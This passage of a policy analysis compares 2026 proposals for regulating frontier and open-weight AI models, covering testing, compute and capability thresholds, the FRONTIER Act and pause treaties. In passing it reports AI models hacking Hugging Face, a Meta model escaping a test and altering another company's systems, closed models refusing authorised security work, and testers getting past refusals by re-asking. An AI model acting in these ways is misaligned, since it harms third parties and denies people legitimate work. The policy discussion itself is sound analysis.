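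The more practical disagreement is over testing. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which might mean waiting until a model has hurt someone. Amodei wants developers to test for danger beforehand and use the results to judge whether open weights are riskier. He also thinks new training methods may make open models safer, and mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio.

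But he doesn't say what should happen when an open model fails. As with SB 1047, mandatory tests could stop some open releases without a ban on open weights, and many of the letter's signatories would probably object.

"Sufficiently capable" also needs a definition. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and academia, but he doesn't say how a regulator would identify them. A first filter of 10^26 operations would probably have missed K3, the strongest open model of the summer. Mishcon de Reya think a capability threshold is the right structure, but they don't think AI companies should be the only ones to set it, because a rich company can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team.

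### Marginal risk

Researchers at Stanford and Princeton, led by Rishi Bommasani, argued that regulators should consider only marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond closed models and older tools such as web search. ComplexDiscovery traces the argument to a policy brief they published in December 2023 and later condensed for the journal *Science*. On this view, a model that repeats what anyone can find in a library adds little danger, even if its answers look alarming.

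Bommasani and colleagues thought the evidence of added danger was thin compared with the alarm in the policy debate. They preferred two alternatives to blanket restrictions on open weights: capability thresholds, and controls at later points where an attacker needs something besides a model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration came to a similar conclusion in its July 2024 report, which Lofgren cited against SB 1047. Both conclusions were about the models of their time, which were much weaker than K3.

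Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on which models K3 is compared with. Its hacking results were weaker than those of the best closed models, but UK AISI and CAISI tested those models with safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capability. The public versions have safeguards on, and an attacker who can't get past them has to use an open model. The best open model before K3 was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which reached only step 11 on average in the simulated network attack. Compared with GLM-5.2, K3 added some risk.

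Each release also changes the baseline for measuring the marginal risk of the next one. Once Moonshot had published K3, another open model of the same ability would add almost no risk, and a slightly better one would add only a little. A series of such releases could greatly increase the danger without any one of them looking dangerous by itself. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by excluding other general-purpose models from the baseline.

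### The evidence by 2026

Recent tests suggest safeguards on open models are weak even before anyone tries to remove them. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the hacking tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes refused, but UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the testers got around this by asking a few more times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, though it was possibly harder to trick than other Chinese open models.

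Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training, and standard tests often failed to detect the damage.

MacCarthy gives an example of a Chinese open model whose guardrails had been deliberately removed. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked it how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This is good evidence that the refusals were gone, but it doesn't establish that the answer was correct or more useful than a textbook, and marginal risk depends on both.

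Known misuse of AI doesn't come mainly from open models. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of them. Criminals do have AI tools they can run privately. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) mentions Xanthorox AI, which was built for cyberattacks and appeared on darknet forums in early 2025. But Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used mostly closed models to plan attacks, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. The worst known incidents of summer 2026 also involved closed models, including the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face.

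This record is weaker evidence than it looks because closed developers can search their logs for misuse and publish what they find, but nobody keeps such logs for private copies of open models. Open models were also less capable than closed ones throughout this period, so attackers may have preferred the better tools.

Hugging Face's defence against the OpenAI hack is the best-known example of a benefit of open models. The company said it used a Chinese open model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models couldn't tell defenders from attackers and refused to process the evidence. Mishcon de Reya points out that the attacking models were running with fewer restrictions than the defenders' own tools. The firm says closed models also regularly refuse legitimate work, such as security tests that a client has authorised in writing.

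Closed developers could solve part of this problem without open weights by giving vetted defenders versions with fewer restrictions, and Mishcon de Reya recommends something like this. But a company under attack can't wait days for approval, and a supplier can withdraw such access at any time. Open models are also cheap. Aspen Digital reports that in two companies' tests of defensive security work, GLM-5.2 did well against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at half the cost.

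Low prices help attackers too. One attempt at the simulated network attack cost UK AISI about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An attacker could try about 70 times with V4-Pro for the price of one attempt with Opus, although V4-Pro usually didn't get as far.

The table shows how far open models trail closed ones, as measured by UK AISI, Epoch AI and CAISI. The CAISI figure comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

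| Evaluator | Period | What it compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024 | Several kinds of task | 5 to 22 months |
| UK AISI | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Overall ability of DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

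UK AISI's two results suggest that the gap in hacking ability narrowed. The other results are hard to compare because the evaluators used different tests and models. Data from the next few months will also matter a lot. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured. K3 came out three months later and was still far behind the best models.

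### What publication means for a compute threshold

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its training compute, so a compute threshold applies in the same way whether the model is open or closed. But publication makes the rule useful for less time, because neither the regulator nor the developer can control the copies once the weights are public.

A threshold can give a regulator months of warning, but K3's testers had much less time. Moonshot published the weights 11 days after launch, and UK AISI and CAISI released their joint results four days before the weights came out. They called the results preliminary, and had run only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. They tested only hacking, so the results provide no information about biology, which worries Amodei more. American law would not have required Moonshot to delay publishing the weights if the testers had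 found something alarming.

The EU's rules could have given more warning. If training K3 took more than 10^25 operations and Moonshot offers it in Europe, the company probably had to notify the Commission well before the launch. Pistillo and colleagues suggested applying some requirements to open models at a lower threshold, and K3 is a good argument for doing so in the United States, where the threshold is usually 10^26.

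Open models also need different tests. Users of a closed model get it with its safeguards in place. Testers should assume that someone will remove an open model's safeguards and retrain it for harm, so they need to measure what it can do after that. Otherwise a developer could pass by training the model to refuse a list of dangerous questions.

### Open weights and the US testing programme

In August the White House seemed to move in the opposite direction. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary programme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release. Officials showed companies the detailed framework on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covered only closed models that had state-of-the-art abilities and posed national security risks, and didn't clearly define either condition. The text also ruled out any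 reading that would restrict open models after release.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told companies the plan might still be extended to open models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

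The White House had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders couldn't check whether it had made the change. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026).

The exemption spares open-weight developers a month's delay and strict rules about which employees can use a model during the review. But Stan notes that most of them weren't shown the framework, so mainly large companies know how the government judges models. PYMNTS adds that banks and shops had begun to consider whether the government had reviewed a model when choosing AI suppliers, who may find it harder to sell an open model that hasn't been reviewed.

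A voluntary programme was also unlikely to cover K3. American companies take part to stay on good terms with the government, a source told Axios, and "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). This is a fair reason to expect little from the programme for Chinese models, but it doesn't explain why the framework would leave out American open-weight developers such as Meta.

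*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the campaign against banning open models "overshot its mark". MacCarthy agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but thinks this doesn't justify exempting open models from safety reviews. His main example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got out of a misconfigured test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the reported framework, publishing the weights would exempt that version from review, even though nobody could withdraw them afterwards. The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for open weights had the same flaw.

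A common objection to testing an open model's safeguards is that users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. This understates the difference, since a closed developer can monitor how customers use its fine-tuning service and cut them off. His case for testing open models is stronger if the tests cover what the model can do without safeguards.

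MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail, and this draws the strongest objection. The journalist Tony Peng argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers from using them. Amodei made nearly the same point about a ban on Chinese models.

MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images even though criminals still get them. Most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run models on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. The argument is more convincing for a model as large as K3, because its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips, which few criminals own. But such a ban would not keep the model from a foreign government, or stop someone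 from distilling it into a model small enough to run on one computer.

It would work much better on a model its developer had not yet published. An American law could make Meta wait for test results, but could do little to make a company in Beijing wait. MacCarthy would therefore make passing the tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, and use that as leverage in talks with China. Amodei also thinks effective testing would need China's participation, and that China might agree to limited cooperation because AI-made biological weapons threaten it too. When MacCarthy wrote in August, the two governments were due to begin AI safety talks in September.

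## The US federal proposals of 2026 and where they draw the line

In his July post, Amodei called for tests of all "sufficiently capable" models but didn't explain how a regulator would identify them. There were four federal proposals for doing so in 2026. An executive order in June relied on secret tests of what a model can do. Also in June, Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25 training operations, but only for companies with large AI revenue or research budgets. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. In September, senators were drafting a bill for models with the most advanced capabilities.

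### A classified test of hacking ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting other officials. The definition does not depend on training compute, model size or company revenue.

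The test concerns only hacking. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the order. This fits the rest of the order, which is mostly about protecting government and private computer systems. The Congressional Research Service says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

Designation doesn't create any duties, and the order rules out using it to create any mandatory licence or approval. A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies, give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, so that they can use the model early to secure critical infrastructure. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate,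 so designation also identifies models that defenders may want early.

Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training a model on its questions. But they also can't tell in advance whether a model will qualify, and outsiders can't check that officials hold every company to the same standard.

### What a capability threshold requires

Applying a capability threshold requires a model to test, an agreed test, and a serious effort to elicit the model's best performance.

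This kind of threshold applies late because there must first be a model to test. Testers can start on a partly trained model, but its abilities may change until training ends, and by then someone may already have stolen the weights. Testing can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face hack showed.

Agreeing on a test means choosing both a task and a pass mark. In the simulated network attack, for example, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps but finished the attack once in ten attempts. A pass mark of 20 steps on average would exclude K3, while a rule covering any model that had ever finished the attack would include it. Neither is obviously the better measure of danger.

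Some dangers have no agreed test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June critique of a proposed governance framework, objected that the framework relied on evaluation methods "that do not yet exist". These included measures of loss of control and of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The institute expected the methods to take several years to develop.

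The effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Testers try different instructions, give the model tools, let it work for longer and switch off its safeguards. They also have to repeat the test, because an attacker may need only one success. Suppose a model can complete an attack in 5% of attempts. The chance that ten attempts all fail is:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

Testers who stopped at ten attempts would see no success 60% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold. They would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At the prices UK AISI paid for its simulated attack, 59 attempts would cost about $5,000 with a Claude Opus model and $70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which both governments and attackers can easily afford.

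A model's hacking ability is easier to test than its biological ability because a computer can rerun the test and score it. Testers can't responsibly let a model help a novice make a real pathogen, so they have to use stand-ins such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks. A high score on these is only indirect evidence of danger.

Capability results are also harder to verify than compute figures. To check them, an auditor needs access to the model and has to judge whether the first testers tried hard enough. Publishing the weights makes this easier because anyone can repeat the tests, but the developer can then no longer withdraw the model if the results are bad.

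In return, a capability threshold is more exact. It can cover a small model that has learned a dangerous skill from a larger one and exempt a huge model without that skill, while a compute threshold would miss the small model and cover the huge one.

Under the June order, the government tests only the models that companies bring to it, so a company could avoid designation by not submitting its models, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan feared. Mandatory testing would solve this problem, but lawmakers would then need another rule to decide which companies it covers.

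### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as in California's SB 53. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill with four co-sponsors from both parties.

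Some duties apply to every such developer, and others depend on the developer's size over the previous 36 months. A developer's revenue and spending include those of its affiliated companies.

| Tier | Size test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with the government; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
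| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, which reports at least every six months |

The bill fixes two weaknesses of SB 53's size test. It measures a developer's size on the first day of every month instead of once a year, and it counts spending as well as revenue.

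But a developer has to meet both conditions, which leaves a gap for well-funded companies with little revenue. A start-up that spent $3 billion in three years and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier, whatever models it had trained. It would still have to publish reports, and it could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas under SB 53 it could not be fined at all.

Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The bill would require them to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which is odd because those advances are one of the main reasons to lower a compute threshold. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) doesn't mention any power to designate a dangerous model below the threshold, a power the European Commission has.

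A threshold that can only rise protects small developers from a regulator that wants to extend its reach. But if a much cheaper model became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

The bill would give the government more power over models above the threshold than any American law has so far. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. This power would cover all three tiers, so a small company with a very large model would also be subject to it.

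The bill has no exemption for open weights. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release makes a new risk assessment necessary. A company that had sold access to a closed model for months would then have to publish a new report before or when it released the weights. This is more sensible than excluding open models from testing, as the White House planned to do in August.

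One definition in the FRONTIER Act may help the largest open-weight developers by requiring licensed assessors to consider a model's expected benefits. The assessors would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards were good enough for those benefits to outweigh the model's catastrophic risk. SB 1047 left it unclear whether developers could cite such benefits.

The bill would also replace the state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, including those in SB 53. The Institute for Security and Technology had warned in June that if a federal law overrides state laws immediately but depends on tests and assessors that don't exist yet, nobody has to follow either set of rules for a while. The FRONTIER Act could create such a gap because large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks, and the very largest would have a year from when the government first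 licensed an assessor with room for new clients.

### Anthropic's framework and the Senate draft

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June. It would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

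Either AI revenue or spending on AI research can bring a company under the framework, so it would cover a rich start-up with no sales, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in its lowest tier. Because the framework counts only revenue from AI, it would exclude large companies in other industries unless they spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the lower compute threshold would cover GPT-5, but the FRONTIER Act would not. Kimi K3's training compute is probably above 10^25 FLOP too, so whether the framework covered it would depend on Moonshot's accounts. Kimi K2.5 would fall below both thresholds.

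Anthropic accepts that this may not work for long, because the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall. The framework says a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense, but doesn't propose one. It recommends that a government agency review the conditions at least once a year and, unlike the FRONTIER Act, doesn't limit changes to increases.

Covered developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months and give an independent evaluator access to their best models. Anthropic thought the government should eventually be able to block or deter unsafe releases, but it offered several options for how, including one that would require officials to sue.

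The framework had weaker incident reporting rules than the FRONTIER Act. It would have required a company to report a loss of control only if someone died or was injured, though the deception of a developer could also have been reportable in some cases. SB 53 has the same death-or-injury limit, which kept the Hugging Face hack outside that law a month later. The House bill covers any loss of control, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report the hack within 72 hours.

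The Senate proposal is much harder to assess. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides and two other people who knew about the talks. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. Under the proposal, developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block certain unsafe models, subject to court challenge. The senators disagreed about who should run the tests.

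The bill would apply to models with "the most advanced capabilities", and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. If that phrase means the best models at any given time, the threshold would rise as models improve and might exclude nearly all open-weight models. The law could cover many more developers if the phrase instead means a fixed list of dangerous abilities. As of September, the senators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which they meant.

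### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates, who usually side with the company against its industry critics, attacked the bill within hours. They objected to how little it would let the government do about a dangerous model, but had few complaints about which developers it covered.

Under the bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would only have to register with the department, and the company they were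 evaluating could pay them.

The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, so the important difference is timing. Under the House bill, the Secretary can stop a model first and defend the decision later. Under the leaked draft, the model stays available until a judge agrees to stop it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

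Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators without standards or licences would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Developers would also choose their assessors under the FRONTIER Act, so some of that pressure would remain, but the government could revoke a lax assessor's licence. In its framework, Anthropic had warned about "evaluator shopping" in June and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. The draft instead let evaluators certify themselves.

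The draft also departed from the framework on state laws. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. The draft would have overridden much of SB 53 and similar laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, such as its rules on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that do AI research.

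Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that weekend in a statement that appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws, whose wording he had called "not precise enough", and to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators. He defended the role of the courts because officials could abuse the substantial power to halt a model, but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said the draft left out some newer ideas, including those in Amodei's essay on pacing AI development.

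Anthropic had reason to fear abuse, since the administration had effectively forced two of the company's models off the market in June. Mowshowitz takes that risk seriously too but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that because the government can already take a model down in practice, a formal power with quick court review would be safer for everyone than improvised pressure. He also argues that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so officials must be able to act before the debate is settled. The FRONTIER Act's short, reviewable orders seem to address both concerns better than the leaked draft.

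### Sacks's objection to 10^25

David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, had a different complaint. On 17 October he wrote on X that some of the draft's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei had again appealed for federal legislation. Leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), so the proposed threshold is about a hundred times lower. Sacks argued that smaller developers would find compliance costs harder to bear than the rich laboratories would.

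Whether he is right depends on whether the leaked draft kept the framework's money test. It probably did, but the evidence is indirect. Cimino called the draft a translation of the framework's ideas "into legislative language", and none of his four criticisms was about a change in which companies it covered. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had told critics in August that Anthropic tries hard to slow down frontier companies while helping smaller rivals, and that many of the rules it favours exempt companies below a certain size. Dropping the test two months later would have been a major reversal. Still, neither Hashim's comparison of the two bills nor the EconoTimes article mentions a money test, and calling the draft a translation doesn't prove that it kept every part of the framework.

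If the draft kept the test, Sacks's objection is mostly wrong about start-ups, because the rules would apply only to companies with at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. The technology newsletter Newcomer described the companies covered by the framework as "not exactly mom-and-pop foundation model companies".

His argument about what will "eventually" happen is stronger. If compute keeps getting cheaper at its recent rate, 10^25 operations will cost less than $2 million in 2028. Any company with $500 million in AI revenue could pay that, so the compute threshold would exclude hardly anyone, and the money test would almost entirely determine which companies are covered. The rules might then cover large software companies that train their own models but are nowhere near the frontier. These companies could afford to comply, but regulators might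 not learn much from their reports.

Sacks is right if Anthropic dropped the test. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and many of the models' developers would be small.

The hundredfold gap is a weaker argument than it sounds because it measures compute, not ability. At Epoch AI's best guess for the pace of efficiency gains, a new model trained with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would be at most about two years behind them in ability. That could be close enough to justify testing it for dangers that stay the same as the leaders improve, such as help with biological weapons.

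Guido Appenzeller and Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took a similar view of how to spare start-ups. In a conversation on the firm's policy newsletter, they argued that thresholds based on compute or training cost fail to separate small companies from large ones, and that revenue may work better. Anthropic's financial test also uses revenue in part. The disagreement is over its other measure, research spending, because that can cover a well-funded start-up before it has many customers.

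Sacks has proposed relying on product liability instead of government approval, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability requires no threshold, because people who are harmed can sue a developer of any size. But it therefore doesn't spare start-ups, and open-weight developers have long worried about being held liable for what others do with their models. It also works badly for the harms in these bills, because a small company can't pay for a billion dollars of damage.

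### Four invented developers

The proposals are easier to compare with examples. Suppose each of these developers has had the same yearly revenue and spending for three years, and all of it comes from or goes to AI:

- a start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, earns $40 million a year and spends $150 million
- an open-weight company that used 2 × 10^26 operations, earns $300 million and spends $400 million
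- a closed laboratory that used 10^27 operations, earns $20 billion and spends $15 billion
- a small company that distilled a model with 10^24 operations in total, earns $5 million and spends $10 million, and has a model that is very good at breaking into company networks

The table includes a version of Anthropic's framework without the money test, since that is what Sacks's objection assumes.

| Developer | Executive Order 14409 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | 10^25 alone | Senate draft |
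|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Only if its model reaches the secret hacking threshold | No | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Open-weight company | Same test, but officials may exclude open models | Yes, as a large developer | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Closed laboratory | Very likely | Yes, as a very large developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled model | Possibly, because its dangerous skill is hacking | No | No | No | Unclear |

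Only the money test exempts the start-up from duties under Anthropic's framework. Without that test, it would have the same duties as a laboratory with 500 times its revenue.

The FRONTIER Act covers the open-weight company and Anthropic's proposal does not, even though Anthropic's compute threshold is ten times lower. The company meets neither part of Anthropic's financial test, because its revenue is below $500 million and its spending is below $1 billion a year. The FRONTIER Act counts spending over three years, and the company's total of $1.2 billion puts it in the large tier, which requires a framework and an annual audit. Comparing the proposals by their compute thresholds alone, as Sacks does, would give the wrong answer for this company. California's SB 53 would put it in the lower tier.

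Small changes in spending would also change which rules apply to the developer. If it spent $300 million a year, its three-year total would be $900 million, and it would drop to the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier. If it spent $1.1 billion a year, Anthropic's framework would cover it.

All the proposals would probably cover the closed laboratories that worry lawmakers most, so the choice of trigger hardly matters for them. The proposals differ much more in what they would require of these laboratories. The executive order would invite them to share their models, while the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a release.

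Only the executive order clearly has a test that could identify the distilled model, and the model's developer would have to volunteer for it. The order wouldn't apply if the model's dangerous skill were in biology instead of hacking. Anthropic's framework deals with distilled models indirectly, by requiring covered developers to watch for large-scale distillation of their models and by creating channels for reporting it. That could help if the teacher model was closed, but the developer of an open teacher model would have no logs to watch.

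### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The executive order is the only one of the four in effect, though the framework for its voluntary testing was still unpublished in September.

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which listed no further action in September. The act was still the main AI safety bill before Congress in October. The Senate negotiators' plans were also unsettled in September. Cruz had cancelled one committee session on AI legislation before the August recess and said another might follow.

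Anthropic's framework remains a company proposal, and its draft bill was awaiting a rewrite in late October. Congress had apparently passed none of these measures by early December, and Amodei was still asking it to act. Unless Congress overrides them first, the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027 alongside California's.

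## Open letters and treaties to pause or slow the largest systems

Under the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and most of the federal proposals, a company can keep training larger models as long as it tests them or reports on them. Other proposals would stop or slow the training itself. A 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause, and a draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

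### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter's signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. They cited OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased training compute, and said that point had arrived.

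Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus signed, according to the news site The Decoder. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI also signed. His company had made its name by publishing the weights of an image generator, so support for a pause didn't come only from critics of open models.

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" could refer to a model's size, its training compute or its performance on tests, so it was unclear which training runs had to stop. OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, so outsiders couldn't have used either as a limit. Nobody can measure a model's performance until it is at least partly trained. The choice of measure would also have mattered for later models. Kimi K2.5 took about a quarter of GPT-4's estimated training compute but is far more capable, so a capability limit would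 have banned it but a compute limit would not.

Criticism began at once, as Ars Technica's *Fearing loss of control, AI critics call for 6-month pause* (2023) noted. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors of an influential paper on the risks of language models replied that the letter dwelt on imagined future dangers and neglected harms already happening, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. This is a fair complaint about emphasis, but it isn't a reason to think a pause would have been harmful.

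Andrew Ng, who later opposed SB 1047, thought that only governments could make every team stop, and that government intervention would be terrible policy. The letter had no good answer on enforcement, and it called for verification without explaining how anyone would do it.

Others argued that a pause would favour the companies already in front, though that depends on how long it lasted. Rivals could have used six months to catch up with OpenAI, because the letter let them train anything up to GPT-4's level, but a longer pause would have stopped them from overtaking OpenAI. Some critics also doubted Musk's motives, since he registered a new AI company that same month, which he announced as xAI in July.

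No major laboratory announced a pause. Some researchers then proposed pauses that would begin only if something went wrong. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the early calls for a moratorium were not tied to tests for dangerous capabilities, and proposes tying pauses to such tests. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

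### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, more than 50,000 people signed, including religious leaders, political figures from the left and the right, and five Nobel laureates.

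The statement calls for a ban on a capability and would not restrict existing products, which probably helped it attract such a mixed group of signatories. But nobody knows how to tell in advance whether a training run will produce superintelligence, and testing afterwards would be too late to prevent it. Governments would need some other measure to enforce the ban.

The following month, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a full draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would prefer to limit models by capability but use compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. The last column of the table applies Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices for chip time.

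| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty | Approximate chip cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring | Up to $7,000 |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring | $7,000 to $700,000 |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | More than $700,000 |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned | More than $70,000 |

In the middle tier, officials would review all the training code and data before the run began. An American and a Chinese inspector at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods from an approved list, and officials could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Officials could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 operations.

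The treaty would also control chips. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. Owners could keep using the chips to run existing models. Officials would track new chips from the factory onwards, and countries outside the treaty generally couldn't buy them.

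The treaty's third group of rules would restrict research on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Officials would class each restricted topic as controlled or prohibited, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

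Scher and colleagues expect such a halt might have to last for decades. They admit that the political will for it doesn't exist.

### Preparing to slow down later

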